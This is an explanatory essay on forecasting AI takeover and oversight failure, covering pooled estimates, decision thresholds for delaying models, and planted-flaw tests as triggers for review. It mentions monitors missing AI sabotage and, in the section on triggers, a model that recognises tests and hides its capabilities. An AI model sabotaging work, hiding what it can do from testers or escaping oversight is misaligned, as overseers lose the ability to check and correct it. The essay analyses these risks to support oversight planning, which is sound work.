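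Underestimating capability leaves less time to prepare oversight. Suppose a company plans to finish a monitoring method in four years, when it expects models to reach some dangerous level of skill. If models reach that level three years early, as AI did on Todd's FrontierMath forecast, the company has only one year. But the same progress also gives it better AI reviewers. Whether underestimating capability should make us more pessimistic therefore depends on whether checking improves as fast as the work that needs checking, which these forecasts didn't cover.

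Accuracy about capability also doesn't show skill at judging safety. Company leaders came closest in forecasting the speed of progress, but that is little evidence of whether their monitors catch sabotage. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between people's short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The accuracy scores covered questions about hydrogen and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so they could hide a correlation that holds only for AI. For now, nobody can settle the argument about AI takeover by citing the most accurate forecasters.

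Sempere (2023) warned in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the subject relative to superforecasters' skill at forecasting. They also cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts' or from failed past predictions.

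### Why a better record will be slow to come

After a catastrophic AI failure, there may be nobody left to score the forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes that an AI takeover has a 50% chance, and knows that she will receive a squared-error penalty only if it doesn't happen. Her penalty would then be 0.25 if she says 50% and zero if she says 0%. The scoring rule is designed to reward honesty, but here it gives her an incentive to understate the risk. Less extreme failures would leave people to do the scoring, but they might not know that oversight had failed.

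Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target, with companies expecting to fall behind if they missed it. A forecast that powerful AI is close can similarly attract money that brings it closer. A warning about oversight can instead help prevent the failure it predicts. If experts say that monitors have a 60% chance of failing and companies respond by building better ones, the monitors may hold and the experts will look like alarmists. A reassuring forecast could turn out wrong because it led companies to cut spending on oversight. Forecasts that assume a stated level of spending partly avoid this problem, but organisers can score only those whose assumption comes true.

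Worried people are also more likely to choose to work in AI safety. In an invented group of 1,000 computer scientists, 900 put the risk of takeover at 2% and 100 put it at 30%, for an average of 4.8%. If 1% of the first group and 30% of the second go into AI safety, the field will have 9 people from the first and 30 from the second. Its average will be 23.5%, although nobody has changed their estimate. Safety researchers learn a great deal after they join, so this is no reason to ignore them, but a survey of the field can't show how much of their concern came from the evidence and how much they already had when they joined. The reverse may happen at AI companies, because the most worried people may refuse to join them.

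Experts also copy one another. Hadshar lists the arguments that teams in the 2022 tournament gave for their dates, and other people's opinions appear among the reasons for both earlier and later ones. Deferring to someone who knows more is often sensible, but it makes a crowd less informative than its size suggests. If n forecasters make errors of similar size, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the crowd is worth this many independent people:

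n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 100 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average forecast is only about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasters. The same is true of a thousand forecasters. Some of that correlation comes from reading the same papers and would remain even if no forecaster copied another.

Finally, people who build AI benefit from some forecasts more than others. Talk of rapid progress attracts investors and staff, while talk of weak oversight attracts regulators, so company leaders have different incentives on the two subjects. Safety organisations and forecasting firms need money too. Financial interests can also affect the tests used to settle forecasts. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know until OpenAI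 announced a model's results. That access can't explain the later successes on open problems, which had no existing solutions, but it is a good reason to have outsiders run the tests.

Even insiders with no stake in the outcome can misjudge what they see. In an early-2025 trial that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Newer tools may well speed programmers up.

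### Three ways to pool estimates

If three people put the chance of AI takeover at 5%, 20% and 50%, the average is 25% and the median, or middle estimate, is 20%.

A third method averages the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three estimates correspond to odds of 0.053, 0.25 and 1. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product:

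(0.053 × 0.25 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.236

0.236 / (1 + 0.236) = 0.19, or about 19%.

The plain average is easiest to defend if the three people hold rival theories, one of which is right, and we have no idea which. Each of their estimates, 5%, 20% and 50%, then has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the overall risk is 25%.

The geometric mean of odds suits people who reason similarly but weigh the evidence differently. Its main advantage is that it gives the same result whether we account for new evidence before or after pooling the estimates. Suppose a failed test doubles the odds that each of the three people assigns to takeover. The pooled estimate rises from 19% to 32% in either order. A plain average gives 37% if they revise their estimates before we pool them, and 40% if we revise the pooled figure afterwards.

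Its weakness is that one extremely confident person can dominate the result.

| Estimates | Plain average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 20%, 50% | 25% | 20% | 19% |
| 0.01%, 20%, 50% | 23% | 20% | 3% |
| 5%, 20%, 99.99% | 42% | 20% | 84% |

This influence is justified if the confident person knows something decisive. It is hard to justify in forecasts of AI takeover, where people have no track record to support such confidence. The median has the opposite fault, because it does not depend on how far away the other estimates are.

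All three methods can be too cautious when people have separate information. Suppose two forecasters start at even odds, and each sees different, independent evidence that raises her estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Their combined evidence gives odds of 16 to 1 (4 × 4), or about 94%, but any of the three methods would give 80%. If the second forecaster had copied the first, 80% would be right. So we need to know where estimates came from to combine them well.

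Combining forecasts improves accuracy on questions that resolve. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86% of winning bots in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts. But adding more forecasters can reduce accuracy. In Wilson's results, the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 trailed them by 12 points per question. Metaculus could pick the best bots because it had scores for them, but no such scores exist for picking the best forecasters of AI takeover.

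No method of combining forecasts works if people are estimating different things. Suppose the 5% is for human extinction by 2100, the 20% for AI takeover at any time, and the 50% for any AI catastrophe, including a dictatorship. One person could hold all three views, so the estimates don't conflict, and neither 25% nor 19% is the probability of any of these events.

Conditional estimates need converting first. If the person who said 50% meant "unless governments slow development", we also need her chance that they will. Suppose she says 60%, and puts takeover at 5% if they do:

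0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.23, or 23%.

If the other two estimates were already unconditional, the plain average falls from 25% to 16%, though nobody has changed their mind.

### Reading a wide spread

Published estimates of AI risk run from near zero to over 98%. Part of that spread comes from differing definitions, which can produce large gaps even within one group. In Hadshar's account, the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI", judged by four tests, was 2060. In a later survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as much. These forecasts would seriously contradict each other if the two terms meant the same thing.

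Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement about risk. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Much of the difference probably comes from what they believed before they saw the data.

Suppose one person puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 1% and another puts it at 50%, and both see evidence four times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. The first moves to about 4% and the second to 80%. The gap between them grows from 49 percentage points to about 76, even though they treated the evidence in the same way. To reach even odds, the first person would need evidence about 100 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe.

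When forecasts differ widely, the shared evidence is too weak to overcome the forecasters' different starting views. That evidence may still be useful, and the truth need not lie near the middle of the forecasts. Close agreement doesn't prove that forecasters know the answer, because they may have copied one another.

Forecasters can find out which kind of disagreement they have by predicting nearer events, such as how many planted flaws reviewers will catch next year. If the forecaster who says 1% and the one who says 50% expect different results, the outcome will favour one of them. If they expect the same result, the outcome won't settle their disagreement, which is about something the test doesn't measure.

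## Making decisions with estimates nobody can verify in time

Companies have to decide whether to train their next models, and governments whether to let them, before anyone can check how accurate the forecasts are. People disagree about whether the published probabilities of disaster should influence these decisions at all.

### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on these probabilities. Much of their argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, has to explain why to the people it burdens. If it bases the restriction on a forecaster's 10% estimate of existential risk, someone has to be able to explain that estimate.

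Forecasters can justify a probability by counting similar events. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Proposed classes for AI include animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of them is relevant to whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

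A reliable theory could substitute for past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from very large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts. Nothing similar links the behaviour of today's AI to a takeover. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but would describe a different technology from the AI that might cause it.

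Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't tell from a forecaster's record whether she exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One reports them exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Telling them apart by their average scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

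This result depends on averaging over all their forecasts. Checking only the forecasts of very rare events would reveal the exaggeration much sooner. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, at least one would happen about 95% of the time, so if none happened, there would be reason to doubt a forecaster who gave 1% to all 300. But a good record on dam failures and volcanic eruptions would still be little evidence of accuracy on AI takeover, so the objection about reference classes holds even if the one about scoring is too strong.

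Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because worried people are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a principle about government rather than evidence about AI, and it gives less guidance when both choices expose people to risks they haven't accepted.

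They recommend policies that would help even if existential risk from AI were negligible. They also support forecasts of nearer milestones, which let forecasters build a track record. Forecasts of how many planted flaws reviewers will catch should qualify. But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

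### Numbers that nobody states

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied to them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for such events are useful and can inform policy. A common defence of this view is that people who decline to give a number still act on one. A government that refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure certain to prevent a $1 trillion disaster is acting as if the chance of that disaster were below 0.1%. If officials stated the figure, others could challenge it.

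However, the implied figure may not reflect what anyone believes, because the government may doubt that the measure would work, lack the legal power to adopt it, or think the money would do more good elsewhere. Stating a number also doesn't make it accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object that these particular probabilities have too little support to justify coercive policies. The defence doesn't answer that objection, but it shows that governments can't escape uncertainty by leaving forecasts out of their decisions.

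Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests asking experts for more than a probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, which gives a "Belief" of 17%, and at most four do, which gives a "Plausibility" of 67%. If we assume the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is 33%.

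An expert's 25% chance of extinction can reflect very different amounts of knowledge. One expert might be fully informed and assign 25% to extinction and 75% to survival. Another might assign 0.1% to extinction, 0.3% to survival and the remaining 99.6% to ignorance. If the share assigned to ignorance is left out, the second expert's chance of extinction is also 25%, because 0.1 is a quarter of 0.4. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

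Those answers would help with oversight, because researchers have a lot of evidence about today's models and none from superintelligent ones. But the answers are still judgements, and combining them is awkward. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. Their combined Belief is 32% if the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, but only 3% or 4% if they represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen.

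### Irving's case for acting first

Irving starts from a similar lack of agreement but reaches the opposite policy, arguing that people should pause AI development now because they can't expect to settle the most basic disputes in time to change course.

He told 80,000 Hours how a slowdown might work. Governments could arrange a pause of at least a few months when companies were close to training a very dangerous model, and companies could move resources from capabilities to safety. Companies might then be able to use safer training methods that are two to ten times slower, which would be hard in an all-out race. A treaty could extend the slowdown across several countries.

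Irving expects progress to continue even under a pause, and accepts that the rules would affect some companies more than others. He also thinks the economic cost would be smaller than it looks, because people are still learning to use existing models. He expects they would keep finding more value in those models even if nobody trained a new one for ten years. He acknowledges that stronger models would do more, but prefers the extra time for safety.

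If a dispute can't be settled in time, waiting for the answer is pointless, but that alone doesn't tell us whether to pause. Someone could accept Irving's premise and still press on because they expect a pause to hand the lead to a careless rival. His conclusion also requires that the harm from racing ahead be worse or harder to reverse than the harm from pausing. This is plausible for a delay of a few months, since a company can resume training later but nobody can take back control after a takeover. A treaty lasting many years would be harder to reverse than a short delay.

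The best moment for a pause is also uncertain. If political leaders will agree to only one six-month pause, it might produce more safety research if it comes later, when AI assistants are stronger. But waiting leaves less room for error in estimating when the danger begins. Irving thinks people are already too close to that point to try to time the pause precisely.

His premise is itself a forecast and may be wrong about some disputes. Tests with planted flaws could show within a year or two whether reviewers are falling behind in checking code. These tests are much less likely to settle how a superintelligent system would behave.

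### Planning for several futures

RAND's April 2026 report, by Sarma and colleagues, offers a way to plan without first agreeing on a probability. The report is about when AGI will arrive, but much of its method also applies to whether people will be able to oversee it. Language models did most of the drafting, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.

Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasting with defence planning. American planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they consider it unlikely, because it is plausible and would have enormous consequences. Forecasts can similarly help people choose which AI futures to prepare for. Forecasters should also say how different decisions would change the outcome. This is especially important for AI because, as a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out, there is no clear scenario in which nobody intervenes, comparable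 to an asteroid that nobody tries to deflect. Companies already work on making AI controllable because customers want products that do what they ask.

Planners can look for measures that do reasonably well in every scenario. Sarma and colleagues include technical expertise in government and independent testing, because both are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI may come soon. People who propose them should state that assumption and revisit it as evidence arrives.

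The same exercise for oversight might look like this:

| Measure | If oversight keeps pace | If it falls behind gradually | If it fails suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular tests with planted flaws | Some reassurance, at modest cost | Early warning | Perhaps no warning |
| A rehearsed way to go back to an older model | Rarely needed | Limits the damage | Helps if people notice in time |
| A six-month delay | Mostly wasted | Time to catch up | Helps only if it comes before the failure |

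The first two measures cost relatively little, so companies can justify them without settling the argument about takeover. Because the delay is expensive, its value depends much more on the probability that oversight will fail.

The report's indicators apply less well to oversight than its method does. The signals Sarma and colleagues consider most robust are growth in computing power, investment and the general movement towards earlier AGI dates, all of which concern capability. A planner who tracked only these would learn how quickly the job of oversight was growing, but not whether people were keeping up with it.

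### When a delay is worth its cost

In a comment on Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher who works on AI risk models recommends starting with the decision and working out what level of risk would change it.

Take an invented company that could delay its next model by six months to improve oversight. The delay costs 2 units of lost benefit. If oversight fails, the average loss is 200 units, counting everything from expensive accidents to takeover. The delay would cut the chance of failure by a quarter. If p is the chance of failure without a delay, then delaying is worthwhile when:

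p × 0.25 × 200 > 2, or p > 4%

People who put the chance of failure at 5% and people who put it at 50% should therefore both choose the delay. If the loss from delay is 10 units instead, the threshold rises to 20% and only the second group should choose it.

| Chance of failure | Expected loss prevented | Net gain if delay costs 2 | Net gain if delay costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.5 | −7.5 |
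| 20% | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 25 | 23 | 15 |

The example also shows when better forecasts are worth paying for. Say the company thinks 5% and 50% are equally likely to be right, and the delay costs 10 units. Using the average of 27.5%, it would delay, for an expected gain of 3.75 units. If a test could first reveal the right figure, the company would delay only at 50%. It would then gain 15 units half the time, or 7.5 on average. The test is therefore worth up to the difference, 3.75 units.

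With the cheaper delay, the test has no value for this decision, because the company would delay whatever the result. It also has no value if the result arrives after the company has trained the model, which is when Irving's argument is strongest.

The decision also depends on how much a delay would reduce the chance of failure. If the cheaper delay cut that chance by only a tenth, the threshold for delaying would rise from 4% to 10%, and people who put the chance of failure at 5% and 50% would again disagree about whether to delay. Asking experts how much a delay would help could therefore be more useful than asking them to refine their overall probability of failure.

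The size of the loss can also decide the result almost by itself. If we count all future generations and raise the loss to a million units, the original threshold falls from 4% to 0.0008%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward justifies belief in God. Anyone who assumes such a large loss should also apply it to the ways a delay could lead to disaster.

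### What acting early can cost

Some drawbacks of a delay are easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued, and that badly designed rules could hamper the use of AI for defence. Compliance costs also fall hardest on small companies, and limits on open models could leave power with a few large developers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew a similar objection when he proposed that leading labs, with government help, agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, warned that a few powerful labs from one country would set the rules, and objected to exempting them from competition law. Such a group might be easier for governments to supervise, but it could leave fewer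 independent experts able to challenge the labs' claims.

Rivals who don't pause can turn a delay from a cost into a danger. In the earlier example, suppose there is a 30% chance that a less careful rival takes the lead, which raises the chance of failure by half instead of cutting it by a quarter. The average reduction is then only:

0.70 × 25% − 0.30 × 50% = 2.5%

Even the delay with the smaller downside is now worthwhile only if the original chance of failure is above 40%. If the rival's chance of taking the lead is more than one in three, the delay increases the risk. A pessimist about oversight would then have more reason to oppose the delay, because the increase is larger when the original risk is high.

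That gives companies a reason to slow down together. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said progress would still be rapid and the benefits of a slower pace would clearly outweigh the drawbacks. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

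Competition may prevent a slowdown even where there is agreement in principle. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations discusses how the companies' incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. The Trump administration wants to stay ahead of China, and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation between countries was "highly unrealistic" at present.

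### Triggers, and whether they would work in time

A trigger is an observation that people agree in advance should prompt a response or a review. It lets them postpone an expensive measure while deciding now what would change their minds.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider any assumption of slow progress toward AGI if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they caution against "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI has passed professional exams and quickly mastered benchmarks that were meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People often dispute what a milestone means once AI reaches it.

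The research trigger may be close. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026. If that share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would pass 50% around February 2027, and an official who checked only each August would next see about 76%. Leading a task under supervision isn't quite the same as automating it, but the example supports the report's view that annual assessments could be too slow.

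Leading AI companies have adopted frameworks in which certain dangerous capabilities trigger stronger safeguards. These safeguards could arrive in time if testers know how to measure a skill, such as helping to design a pathogen, and test for it before anyone uses the model. The frameworks are less suited to a loss of oversight. A capability test can show that a model has become more powerful, but finding out whether people can still check its work requires a different test. A model that recognises tests might also hide what it can do. And if a company tests a model only before public release, it may already have been using the model internally for a long time.

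Outside evaluators could make it harder for a company to ignore its own warnings. Huamani and Chan report that Anthropic has committed to giving such evaluators ongoing access, with offices, badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution noted that the arrangement would remain voluntary and under company control until the companies settled and published the details. Access also doesn't give evaluators the power to stop a training run.

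Amodei has proposed giving governments such power over releases. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called in June for mandatory testing and legal authority to block dangerous deployments, which went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. He has since suggested an international "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, but both ideas remain proposals. The American government suspended access to two Anthropic models in June, but only after their release.

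A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it in time. Amodei wrote in June that early policy action was at least a year behind AI's progress. If Christiano is right that, without a slowdown, superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, a government that takes a year to respond could easily be too late. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

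A trigger for oversight therefore has to allow for the time people need to respond:

trigger level = lowest acceptable level + rate of decline × response time

Suppose a company's reviewers must catch at least 70% of planted flaws, their catch rate is falling by 5 percentage points a quarter, and the company needs two quarters to respond. It should set the trigger at 80%. If the decline then accelerates to 15 points a quarter, the catch rate will fall to 50% by the time the company responds.

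Setting the trigger higher allows more time but causes more false alarms. If reviewers' true catch rate is steady at 85%, a quarterly test with 100 planted flaws will show a rate below 80% about 7% of the time. Over two years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 42%. This is a good reason to start with a small response, such as repeating the test with more flaws and holding off on giving AI any new unsupervised work. The company could reserve a six-month delay for a decline that the second test confirms.

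Such a trigger could plausibly work in time when the task is code review, because reviewers' performance may decline gradually and testers know the right answers. It would be much less reliable for judging whether a new model is safe, because a team that can't recognise a bad safety argument may not be able to write a realistic one for the test.
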